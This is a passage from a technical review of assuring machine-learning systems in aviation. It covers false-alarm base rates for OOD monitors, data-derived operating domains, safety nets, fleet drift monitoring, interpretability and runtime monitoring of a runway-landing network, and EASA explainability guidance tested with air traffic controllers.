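Grewal and colleagues' best method scored 94%. With no false alarms, that score means it detected about 93% of the failures. But a monitor that detected every failure could reach the same score with only 61% of its alarms true. Weighting misses more heavily than false alarms is defensible when a miss means a crash, but it can give a high score to a monitor with so many false alarms that people would soon switch it off. A test without false alarms also does not show that they are rare. Three hours of normal driving without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one an hour.

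### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Suppose a monitor checks 10 pictures a second, 1 picture in 10,000 is OOD, and the monitor flags 95% of the OOD pictures and 1% of the normal ones. An hour has 36,000 pictures:

- About 3.6 are OOD, and the monitor flags 3.4 of them.
- About 35,996 are normal, and the monitor flags 360 of them.

Only 3.4 of about 363 alarms are true, or 0.9%. A pilot who assumed every alarm was false would be right 99% of the time. Better detection hardly helps, since flagging every OOD picture would raise the share of true alarms only to 1%. To make half the alarms true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500. A published false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore of little use without knowing how often the monitor makes a decision and how rare the event is.

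The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags in a row, which works best if errors are independent from one picture to the next. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the detector itself. Some are isolated, and changing a single pixel might remove them. Others occur because the training data had few pictures of a certain kind, and these are likely to continue in the next picture. Conventional filters are designed for isolated errors. A monitor's false flags can also persist, because an unusual but harmless cloud stays in view for a while.

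In the table, the OOD pictures come as one episode of 36 pictures, or 3.6 seconds, every ten hours. "Persistent" means that a false flag has a 90% chance of continuing in the next picture, while the overall rate of false flags is still 1%.

| Rule for an alarm | False flags | False alarms in ten hours | Chance of detecting the episode | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | Either kind | 3,600 | Nearly 100% | 0.9% |
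| 3 flags in a row | Independent | 0.4 | Nearly 100% | 74% |
| 3 flags in a row | Persistent | 292 | Nearly 100% | 0.3% |
| 30 flags in a row | Persistent | 17 | 28% | 1.6% |

A delay of 0.3 seconds almost solves the problem if errors are independent, but if they persist, even a three-second delay leaves 17 false alarms and makes the monitor miss most real episodes. The three-second delay would also use up all of ThirdEye's longest lead time. Developers therefore need to measure how long false flags last on real recordings, because a rate per picture doesn't show this. If the flags persist, better features or a better monitor will help more than a longer filter.

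### What the pilot is told, and what the system does by itself

These numbers rule out sending raw flags to the cockpit. The system can still use a brief flag without showing it to the pilot, for example to make the tracker give less weight to a detection or to mark part of the recording for engineers. The pilot should receive a message only when the evidence has lasted long enough to change what they should do.

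The message's content depends on the monitor. A contrast check can support "Traffic detection unreliable: sun glare on the left". The pilot can verify the glare at a glance and may be able to correct it by turning. An autoencoder can support only "Traffic detection unreliable", without the cause. A raw confidence of 0.7 is probably the least useful thing to display, because the pilot would have to decide within seconds what to do about it for every detection. Whichever message the designers choose, the pilot needs a procedure for responding to it.

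The system could instead react automatically, using a simple monitor that hands control to a simple backup when the network behaves incorrectly. The Military Aviation Authority favours such designs, but Cima and colleagues doubt that they are a general solution. A safe reaction may be hard to find. A taxiing aircraft can brake, for example, but stopping on a runway can be dangerous. Recognising danger may also be as hard as the original task, since a monitor that could reliably find every aircraft the detector missed would itself be a better detector. Even a perfect monitor guarantees only that someone learns of the failures, which may still be frequent.

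They conclude that the network, the tracker and the OOD monitor should together carry a high assurance level, and that engineers can't lower this level by adding another safety monitor. This seems right for detecting traffic, where a simple monitor has no independent source of information about the traffic. It is less convincing for the runway finder, because satellite navigation provides a separate, well-understood check on its output.

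### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Every input monitor needs a boundary to check inputs against. Experts usually define this boundary early in development, which works poorly when parameters depend on one another in complicated ways. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive it from recorded operations instead.

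Each recorded state xᵢ, such as a combination of altitude, speed and distance, becomes an anchor point. A new state x has an affinity αᵢ to each anchor, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

If a state has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and none to the others, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. Developers decide what share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake, then set the threshold using recorded states they held back.

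Because the boundary follows the data, it can exclude forbidden combinations of individually allowed values. Christensen and colleagues tested this on a simplified vertical collision-avoidance system by removing a region from the ODD. A convex hull, the tightest boundary around the data without dents or holes, wrongly accepted 55% of the test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers supplied examples of forbidden states.

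The method rejects many valid states. In the main test, more than 99% of the states it accepted were inside the known ODD. But with wrong exclusions allowed at 10%, it recognised only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal system, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. A 10% allowance is also high for a monitor. Collision-avoidance systems of this type update about once a second, so wrongly excluding 10% of states would produce 360 false flags an hour, as in the example above.

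The affinity falls gradually, so designers can define a caution zone before the limit. However, it measures how familiar a state is rather than how safe it is. If crews regularly flew unstable approaches while the recorder was running, the ODD would include those approaches. Christensen and colleagues present the result as one piece of evidence for a safety case and still want experts to specify exclusions. The method also handles only a modest number of measured values, so for a camera system it could cover altitude and contrast but not raw pixels.

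### Safety nets

For a few systems, engineers can list every error in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* does this for the same two collision-avoidance systems. The correct answers for both systems already exist in huge tables, and the networks only compress them. The developers run each network on every point of its table and store the points where it gives a wrong answer in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks this smaller table first and uses the network only if the current state isn't there.

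The networks were correct on 99.65% of the points for the horizontal system and 97.77% for the vertical one. The vertical system still needed roughly 800,000 stored corrections, which took up 99.4% of its 223 megabytes. It is still far smaller than the original 4-gigabyte table and fits in current avionics computers. On the points in the table, the combined system is always correct and raises no false alarms, because the monitor looks up known errors instead of estimating them.

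However, real states fall between the points, so the system rounds each one to the nearest point before looking it up. The guarantee doesn't cover the effect of this rounding. A state far outside the table would also have a nearest point, so the system still needs a range check. This approach wouldn't work for the aircraft detector, because nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible picture.

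### Drift across a fleet

Inputs can also drift gradually from the distribution the ODD assumed, without any single input looking strange, and the model may then generalise less well. EASA gives this as a reason for the developer to record data from daily operation. The airline has a separate duty to monitor how safely its crews use the system, as part of its own safety management.

One aircraft collects too little data to reveal drift quickly. Suppose 5% of approaches in the development data were hazy. An aircraft that makes four approaches in a day has a 19% chance of meeting haze at least once, so one hazy approach is not evidence of drift. A fleet of 50 such aircraft makes 200 approaches a day, of which about 10 should be hazy, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 24 are hazy, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance, provided the approaches are independent. If many of them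 were to airports under the same bank of fog, the excess may be due only to that day's weather, and the developer should wait for more days of data.

The fleet average can hide a problem too. If 10 of the 200 approaches were to one foggy airport and all 10 were hazy, while the others were clear, the share of hazy approaches would be exactly 5%. The developer would have to check each airport separately to notice. But testing 100 airports for five parameters each day, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, would produce five false alarms a day on average. Engineers on the ground would therefore face the same base-rate problem as pilots, but with more time to investigate.

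Comparing aircraft helps to find the cause of a drop in contrast. The weather or season has probably changed if contrast drops across the whole fleet, but a mechanic should check the lens if only one aircraft is affected.

These checks examine only the inputs, so they need no labels. They can't show whether the network's answers have become worse, so someone also has to label a sample of recent pictures and measure the errors. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines an experimental detector of military and civilian vehicles. Monitoring after the paper's certification process revealed what the paper calls label drift, which arose because the detector encountered vehicles and conditions missing from its data. A brightness check might never reveal a similar change, such as a new type of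 drone, because the pictures would otherwise look normal.

Once developers have confirmed drift, they can narrow the permitted conditions immediately, or collect new data, retrain and verify a new version. Under Sridhar and colleagues' scheme, significant updates trigger recertification. Their own case study lost marks under this scheme because it had no structured process for updates after certification.

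## A landing system: checking and monitoring the model's internal features

An input monitor can show that a picture looks normal, but not that the network has picked out the runway in it. Rules over activations, like those for TaxiNet, come closer to showing this, but someone has to list and label the features first. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, find features without needing labels. The Stanford University group uses these features before approval to examine what a model has learned, and in flight to decide whether to trust an answer.

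Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal representations and computations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the field's aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour.

### From a picture to four corners

The system estimates an aircraft's position from a single camera picture. The design assumes that an earlier stage has cropped the picture around the runway. The network then locates the runway's four corners, and the system uses conventional geometry to calculate the position from the corners and the runway's known dimensions. The network must locate the corners very precisely, because from several kilometres away the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

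The network is a vision transformer. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches and describes each patch with a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Each embedding takes in information from other patches as it passes through the layers, but it still corresponds to one place in the image.

The output layer is tiny, with 384 weights for each corner, or 1,536 in all. For corner k, it multiplies its weights wₖ with the embedding z of every patch p, which gives 256 scores. It turns the scores into positive numbers α that add up to one, and uses these to average the patch centres c:

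αₚ = exp(wₖ·zₚ) / Σ exp(wₖ·z), corner position = Σ αₚcₚ

Suppose two patches score 2 and 0, and the rest score too low to matter. The two patches get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If their centres are 100 and 114 pixels from the left edge, the network places the corner at about 101.7 pixels. An output layer this simple can do little computation, so any information about the runway that the answer depends on must already be in the embeddings.

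The pictures come from LARD 2.0, an open dataset that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) built by rendering the same approaches with several programs. The Stanford group used pictures from four of them: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. About 64% of the pictures come from airports with parallel runways, so the group painted a small coloured square in one corner of the picture to show which runway the network should locate.

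On test pictures, a network that had already learned from a large collection of ordinary images had a median error of 1.9 pixels and a mean of 4.4. The mean is much higher because of a minority of difficult pictures, such as those where something partly hides the runway. A network trained from scratch had a median error of 3.2 pixels and a mean of 7.4.

### Writing a patch as a sum of atoms

Research on transformers suggests that a feature corresponds to a direction in the embedding rather than to one of its 384 numbers. More haze in a patch would therefore shift many of the numbers at once, in fixed proportions. A network can store more features this way than the embedding has numbers, provided that few features occur together.

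Sparse dictionary learning searches for these directions, which Valentin and colleagues call atoms. It writes each embedding as

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

where the d's are the atoms and at most eight of the coefficients x differ from zero. If the columns of Z are the embeddings, those of D the atoms and those of X the coefficients, the task is to

minimise ‖Z − DX‖², with at most eight non-zero entries in each column of X.

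The researchers used an algorithm called K-SVD. It chooses coefficients while holding the atoms fixed, then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps.

In an invented example with three numbers per patch, there are four atoms:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0), sky
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0), grass
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1), haze
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), runway edge

A patch has the embedding (1.2, 1.6, 0.5). Its dot products with the atoms d₁ to d₄ are 1.2, 1.6, 0.5 and 2.0, so d₄ fits best. Subtracting 2d₄ leaves (0, 0, 0.5), which is 0.5d₃. The patch is therefore represented as runway edge with weight 2 and haze with weight 0.5, whereas someone reading the raw numbers would have inferred sky and grass.

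For the real network, the researchers fitted 512 atoms to about 237,000 embeddings. Most of the embeddings came from the four patches in each picture that most influenced the corners, because sky and fields would otherwise have dominated the data. Sums of eight atoms reproduced more than 90% of the variance in the embeddings.

Whether 90% is enough depends on what the other 10% contains. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) split up the embeddings of a driving network with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to find the atoms. They ran the driving network on the rebuilt embeddings and measured a score that covers collisions, lane keeping and progress. A version that kept 99.2% of the variance scored 0.55, while one that kept 90.5% scored 0.24. Keeping more variance didn't always raise the score, since a version that kept 96.5% scored higher than one that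 kept 98.1%. Engineers could run the same test on the landing network by passing rebuilt embeddings to the output layer and measuring the error in pixels.

### Sorting content from style

The atoms are unlabelled, so Valentin and colleagues compare the four image sources to sort them into content, such as runway edges and markings, and style, such as colour and haze. A runway edge should appear about equally often in all four sources. For each atom, the researchers measure the share of patches in which it is active in each source. They then divide the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV). They class the half of the atoms with the lowest CVs as content and the other half as style.

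The atoms and shares in this table are invented:

| What the atom responds to | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway edge | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 0.14 |
| X-Plane's grass texture | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.73 |
| Blur in satellite photographs | 0% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.58 |

The blur is as irrelevant to the runway's position as the grass texture, but its CV is only a third as high because three of the four sources use satellite imagery, so it could easily end up in the content half. Bougacha and colleagues also found that detectors trained on ArcGIS images did reasonably well on Bing Maps images and vice versa, so those two sources are hardly independent.

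Anything common to all four sources is a worse problem. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if every picture has a clear sky, atoms that respond to it will be mistaken for content. LARD 2.0 contains only clear weather, so an atom that responds to the sharp contrast between sunlit tarmac and grass would look stable until it was tested on overcast images.

The sorting can also fail the other way. If runway markings are sharp in X-Plane but blurred in satellite photographs, an atom for sharp markings will count as style. Because the dividing line is the median, half the atoms always count as content, even in a network that has learned only colours.

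So stability across four sources is evidence that an atom represents content, but not proof. The researchers also looked at the patches that activated some atoms most strongly. The content atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style atoms to rendering artefacts and textures. This is encouraging, but the published selection has only four atoms of each kind, and the researchers describe it as slightly curated. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies similar methods to an aircraft classifier, cautions that a set of similar-looking pictures may not show that a feature influences the output.

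### How much the answer relies on content

To measure influence, Valentin and colleagues give each atom a reliance score:

score = ‖Wd‖ × average of |x|

W holds the output layer's weights, so the first factor measures how strongly that layer responds to the atom's direction. The second measures how much of the atom the patches contain on average. Content atoms received 82% of the total score, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over five training runs.

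This number is weaker evidence of reliance on content than it seems, because the average of |x| depends on how often an atom is active. If the output layer responded equally to every atom, content atoms would still get 80% of the total, because they are active in 6% of patches from all four sources, while style atoms are active in 6% of patches from only one. The network trained from scratch also scored 80%, although its errors were about 70% larger, and Valentin and colleagues accept that reliance on content can't explain the difference between the two networks. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, as it is for saliency maps.

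The score also counts atoms that cannot move a corner. Suppose haze covers the whole picture and adds 3 to the score of every patch. The two patches from the earlier example now score 5 and 3 instead of 2 and 0, but their shares remain 0.88 and 0.12, and the corner stays at 101.7 pixels. The haze atom would still add to the reliance on style. Switching off each atom and recalculating the corners would avoid both problems, but Valentin and colleagues leave this for future work.

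### Out-of-model-scope

For the runtime monitor, the researchers average the embeddings of a picture's patches, using the same shares α that determine the corners. They write the result as a sum of at most eight atoms and note which atoms are active. A simple classifier then estimates the probability that the network has what it needs:

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

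Each a is 1 if its atom is active and 0 if not. The researchers don't allow b to be positive or any β to be negative, so the monitor rejects a picture by default and an active atom can only count towards accepting it. A penalty on the size of the β's sets most of them to zero.

For example, let b = −3, with β = 2 for a runway edge and β = 2.5 for threshold markings. With neither atom active, p is 0.05. It rises to 0.27 with the edge alone and to 0.82 with both. If the limit is 0.5, the system rejects a picture that has only the edge and can report that the markings are missing, which an autoencoder or an ensemble can't do.

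Valentin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope if the embeddings lack the content features that the output relies on. They present the idea as new, but the term already had another meaning. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as all the inputs that the model answers correctly.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
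|---|---|---|
| ODD | Do the conditions match the specification? | The approach is too steep |
| OOD input | Does the picture resemble the training data? | The camera adds heavy noise |
| OOD output | Are the outputs unusual or contradictory? | Five networks put a corner in five places |
| Out-of-model-scope (Guérin and colleagues) | Is the answer wrong? | A corner is 50 pixels off |
| Out-of-model-scope (Valentin and colleagues) | Are the necessary features missing? | No atom for runway markings is active |

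Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by the model errors they catch. In one of their examples, brightening a set of pictures reduces a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures as out-of-distribution (OOD) would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, partly because that standard avoids deciding what counts as OOD.

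The two definitions of out-of-model-scope can contradict each other. Suppose the crew selects the right-hand runway and the network finds the corners of the left-hand one. Every runway atom may be active, so the Stanford monitor would accept an answer that could put the aircraft on the wrong runway. Some of the same researchers had already worked on checking outputs in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which combined calibrated uncertainties with an integrity test adapted from satellite navigation. That test might not help here either, because the corners of the wrong runway can be consistent with one another. Comparing the network's answer with the aircraft's satellite position would probably help.

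Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on a runway detector that made errors on 20% of 2,212 rendered test pictures. Their internal monitor uses no atoms. It checks whether the numbers near the network's output are within the ranges seen for correct detections. These percentages follow from their results:

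| Monitor | Pictures with errors that it rejected | Pictures without errors that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD: aircraft position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| OOD: brightness, saturation, entropy, edges | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would have the same number in both columns, so the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance on these pictures. The internal monitor was clearly better. But using all three together rejected 39% of the good answers to catch half the bad ones, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

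The internal monitor did much worse on corrupted pictures. Under the heaviest random noise, the detector failed on 82% of pictures, and the internal monitor rejected only 6% of those failures. The OOD monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected every picture. A monitor that relies on a network's internal numbers can fail along with the network, so it makes sense to check the input first. The Stanford monitor could have the same weakness.

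### A test with and without runways

Valentin and colleagues tested their monitor on the artificial task of distinguishing crops that contained the runway from crops of the same pictures that left out all four runway corners. They fitted the classifier on 70% of the crops and evaluated it on the rest. With one setting of the penalty, the classifier selected about 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them content atoms, and reached an AUROC of 0.96.

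AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen crop with a runway scores higher than a randomly chosen crop without one. If three runway crops score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two empty crops score 0.5 and 0.1, the runway crop scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The number of false alarms a pilot would get depends on the limit the designers choose, so the AUROC alone doesn't determine it. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 that rejects 1% of good crops catches only about 56% of the empty ones. To catch 95%, it would have to reject about 20% of good crops. Because a camera takes several pictures a second, neither setting would be acceptable without combining pictures over time.

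The task is also easier than the monitor's task in flight would be. A crop without a runway means the earlier cropping stage has failed. The more dangerous case is a crop that shows the runway but leads the network to place a corner ten pixels from its true position. The gap between the median and mean errors suggests that the test set contains such pictures, and a low score on those would be much stronger evidence for the monitor. New pictures would be better still, because the researchers also used the test pictures to learn the atoms.

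About seven of the 34 selected atoms count as style. Some may be runway features that fell on the wrong side of the median, such as markings that are sharp in only one source. Others may be real style features that coincide with runways, such as the way tarmac looks in Bing Maps. General haze or colour is a less likely explanation, because both crops come from the same picture.

In real flight, a tarmac texture might be absent, which would lower the score of a good picture, or it might appear on a car park and raise the score of a bad one. Engineers could inspect seven atoms by hand in an afternoon, then refit the monitor with only the content atoms and measure how far the AUROC falls. The 78% is weak evidence that the monitor gives more weight to runway structure. An atom active in only one source can help only with that source's pictures, so fitting tends to select stable atoms whatever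 they represent.

### From rendered pictures to real flight

None of the four sources is a camera on an aircraft. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used real flight pictures from Airbus. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime pictures and another on 10,000 simulated pictures from X-Plane, then tested both on 200 real daytime pictures from other airports. The detector trained on real pictures scored 58.6 and the one trained on simulated pictures scored 59.0, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher scores mean more accurate boxes. Training on both sets raised the score to 65.3.

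On real night pictures, the detector trained on real daytime pictures scored 15.2, while a detector trained on simulated pictures that included night scenes scored 43.2. For this task, having the right conditions in the training data mattered more than having real photographs.

This result is encouraging for simulation, with two reservations. The detectors had learned from ordinary photographs before either kind of training, and a box can score reasonably well without the two-pixel accuracy the landing system requires. However, when Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on X-Plane pictures, it did poorly on their other sources.

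A detector could work on real pictures even if Valentin and colleagues had sorted its atoms incorrectly. To check the sorting, engineers could use the hand-labelled pictures from real landings in the original LARD dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). An atom that is stable across the four rendered sources but inactive on the real pictures should lose its content label. LARD 2.0 also has pictures from a second flight simulator, which the Stanford study leaves out. Both simulators can produce clouds and darkness, so their pictures could reveal atoms that depend on clear skies.

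### What EASA means by "situation representation"

Valentin and colleagues present their method as a response to EASA's guidance. They interpret Issue 2 as guidance to monitor the input, the output and the model's "situation representation", which they take to mean the embeddings. They cite objectives HF-01 and HF-03 and the guidance on HF-05 in support.

Objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05 concern human-AI teaming, which EASA covers in its human factors chapter. EASA wrote them for Level 2B systems, which work with a person towards a shared goal. Under HF-01, the system should be able to build its own situation representation. EASA defines this as a collection of the states of the environment, the system and the end user, which the system processes to project the situation into the near future. EASA chose the term to avoid attributing "situation awareness" to a machine. Under HF-03, the system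 and the user should share an understanding of the situation, and the system should be able to revise its own version when the user asks. Under HF-05, the system should be able to recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one.

The landing network does none of this. Its only input is a single picture, so it has no information about the pilot or the aircraft's other systems, and no earlier pictures from which to project anything. HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05 also don't require anyone to monitor the representation. The paper goes too far in describing its results as the first concrete piece of the representation-level evidence "that EASA learning-assurance guidance demands".

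The method fits other parts of the guidance better. The sorted atoms could be one of the explanation methods chosen under EXP-03, or part of the argument that the network has no unintended behaviour. The monitor could support the confidence checks of EXP-04 and EXP-07. Among the teaming objectives, the closest match is probably HF-06, which isn't one of the three the paper cites. Under HF-06, the system should be able to diagnose its own problems in abnormal situations, distinguishing between not working, working but giving inappropriate output, and relying on unreliable information. A report that runway markings are missing from the embeddings would help with that diagnosis.

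### Switching features off, and finding them again

Motzkus and Bernhard studied driving networks that score possible paths for the car. They switched off features that seemed to be behind bad choices, a step that the landing study leaves for later. The networks then did better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This is much stronger evidence that the features influence the networks' choices than a reliance score is.

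They also found two things an approver would want to know. A feature for "car ahead" affected one network's traffic-light score, probably because cars in the training data often stop at red lights. The network might therefore misjudge a light if the car ahead ran it. In another network, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, so the camera seemed to contribute nothing.

A safety case would also need the same features to reappear when engineers repeat the analysis. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders from different random starting weights on the same language model. In one case, only 30% of the features appeared in both sets. They conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a definitive list of what the network uses. The experiments in *Unstable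 Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) are somewhat reassuring, because the features that reappeared carried most of the information and each of the others had little effect on its own.

K-SVD may behave differently from an autoencoder, and Valentin and colleagues list stability across retraining runs as further work. Their five runs gave similar totals, such as 34 ± 6 atoms, but this doesn't show that the runs found the same atoms. A requirement tied to a particular atom might therefore need rewriting after retraining, like the TaxiNet rules.

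Other research suggests two more checks that a certification file might include. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that measures such as reconstruction error don't show whether features are meaningful, and tests features against concepts that people have labelled. For the landing network, someone would have to label a few hundred patches as "threshold marking" or "runway edge", which brings back some of the manual work that the atoms were meant to avoid. *Explainable AI* proposes checking explanations against physical laws and other established relations, and keeping the results as an audit trail for regulators. Runway geometry suits this kind of check because a runway should appear half as wide at twice the distance, and the patches where the edge atoms are active should move closer together in proportion.

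*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) describes how to build explanations into every stage of the British health service's existing safety process and keep monitoring them after a system enters use. In aviation, a developer could add each content atom's activity to the fleet data it checks for drift. For example, if the atom for runway markings became less active at a single airport, the paint there might be worn.

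## Air traffic controllers: explanations for people at work

An air traffic controller may have only seconds to judge a machine's advice, with twenty other aircraft on the radar screen, while an engineer can take an afternoon to inspect the features inside a network. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to break both limits, called a conflict, the controller gives one of them a clearance, such as a new heading or altitude.

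Several European projects have built systems that suggest these clearances and tested them with controllers. Explanations helped less than the researchers had expected.

### From EXP-10 to EXP-19

Under EXP-10, the company decides for each output whether the user needs an explanation at all. EASA then breaks operational explainability into five attributes, so that somebody can assess it:

| Attribute | Objectives | For advice on a conflict |
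|---|---|---|
| Understandable | EXP-11 | Nobody can mistake "right 10°" for "heading 010" |
| Relevant | EXP-12 | The controller can use it to judge whether the turn is appropriate |
| Level of detail | EXP-13, EXP-14 | It suits the task, the situation and the user, who can adjust it if the system allows |
| Timely | EXP-15, EXP-16 | It comes while the controller can still use it, with more on request |
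| Valid | EXP-17 | The reason on the screen is the real one |

EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover what users learn and do when a monitor detects a problem.

For EXP-12, EASA lists things an explanation might contain: the system's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-off between safety and cost, its data sources, and the context in which developers trained it. Controllers could not read all of that for every advisory, so the company has to weigh detail against the mental effort of reading it. EASA expects experts to need less detail than novices. It also expects users who trust the system to accept less detail. That is probably true, but shortening explanations for this reason would make bad advice harder to notice for the users who trust the system most.

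The need for explanation also depends on the AI level. At Level 1A, EASA asks for nothing beyond ordinary interface design. Its example is a tool that analyses climb profiles when a controller checks whether a climb is free of conflicts. EASA's specific guidance on explainability starts at Level 1B, where the controller has to accept or refuse a suggestion. At Level 2B, the controller and the system can each propose a plan and negotiate, so an explanation has to compare the two plans and show why one is better.

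The EU regulation on air traffic services has no human factors requirements for the design of equipment, while cockpit designers can build on an existing certification rule about crew error. These objectives therefore add more for controllers' tools than for cockpits.

### Before, during and after an action

EASA counts training as a form of explanation, which it calls latent explainability. A controller who has learned that a system tends to turn the aircraft passing behind the other can later work out the reason for a turn without reading an explanation.

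During operation, the user should be told about an action beforehand if it affects how the operation continues. EASA's example is a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. The crew should know before this happens because it changes how the aircraft flies and could startle them. During an action, the user needs information with long-term consequences, such as a change of strategy. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards, automatically or on request.

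*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool for this last stage. Controllers and instructors can replay a conflict step by step to see how the agent classified it, which strategy it picked from a ranked list and how it changed the plan. According to the paper, this much detail is an unnecessary burden in routine work.

Sometimes a user can't absorb any explanation. *FOCUS* presents a cockpit assistant that helps pilots flying alone after a sudden shock. It brightens and dims the cockpit lights to set a breathing rhythm, and draws attention to information the pilot may have missed. Five pilots tried it in an A320 simulator and liked it.

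### One advisory at three levels of detail

Suppose that Alpha 12 is flying east and Bravo 34 north, both at 35,000 feet and 450 knots. Alpha 12 is 46.5 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and Bravo 34 is 43.5 miles from it. If neither turns, they will pass 2.1 miles apart in six minutes. If Alpha 12 turns right by an angle θ, the smallest distance between them becomes

d = |46.5(1 + sin θ) − 43.5 cos θ| / √(2 + 2 sin θ)

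For a turn of 10°, d is 7.7 miles. The system could present this advice in three ways:

| Version | What the controller sees |
|---|---|
| Short | Alpha 12: right 10°, behind Bravo 34. Closest distance 7.7 miles instead of 2.1. Conflict in 6 minutes. |
| Medium | The same, with a diagram on the radar screen that marks headings from 12° left to 5° right as blocked |
| Full | The same, with text: "Right 5° leaves only 4.9 miles. Right 15° leaves 10.4 but adds 3.1 miles to the route, against 1.4 for right 10°. Left 15° leaves 6.2 and passes in front. Assumes constant speeds. Alpha 12 can turn back after 6 minutes." |

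A controller with 10 seconds to decide needs the short version. One who knows the diagram well could probably use the medium version too, because it shows at a glance how much room there is to change the advice. The full version suits a controller with two minutes, which is enough time to read the text, compare the alternatives and look for other traffic in the way.

The aircraft keep moving while the controller reads the explanation. If the 10° turn starts after 10 seconds, it still gives 7.5 miles of separation, but after two minutes it gives only 5.8, and the explanation on the screen is wrong unless the system has updated it. A controller can therefore use the full explanation only if the system detects conflicts early, or in training, where an instructor can pause the traffic.

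### MAHALO: the controller's own style against a better display

In an earlier project, sixteen controllers accepted advice more often, and responded faster, when it was a disguised replay of their own earlier solution. Some still rejected their own solutions, believing that a machine had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated this behaviour with fourteen controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

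The EU project MAHALO then varied both the style of the advice and its transparency. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes an experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a new heading for each conflict.

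The advice could be personal (modelled on the individual controller's solutions), group (modelled on the controllers' combined solutions) or optimal (calculated without regard to anyone's habits). The simplest of the three displays showed a line for the advised heading. Another added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the most detailed added text that included the distance the advice aimed for. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two traffic scenarios, A and B.

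| | Italy, A | Italy, B | Sweden, A | Sweden, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the optimal advice aimed for | 6.6 miles | 7.7 miles | 10.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
| Acceptance | Optimal usually accepted unchanged, the others adjusted | No significant difference | Personal usually accepted unchanged | Personal and group usually accepted unchanged |
| Agreement | Highest for optimal | Depended on style and display together | Lowest for group | Lowest for optimal |
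| Workload | No significant difference | Slight effect of style | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Response time | No significant difference | No significant difference | Faster for personal than for group | No significant difference |
| Overall effect of a more detailed display | None | None | None | None |

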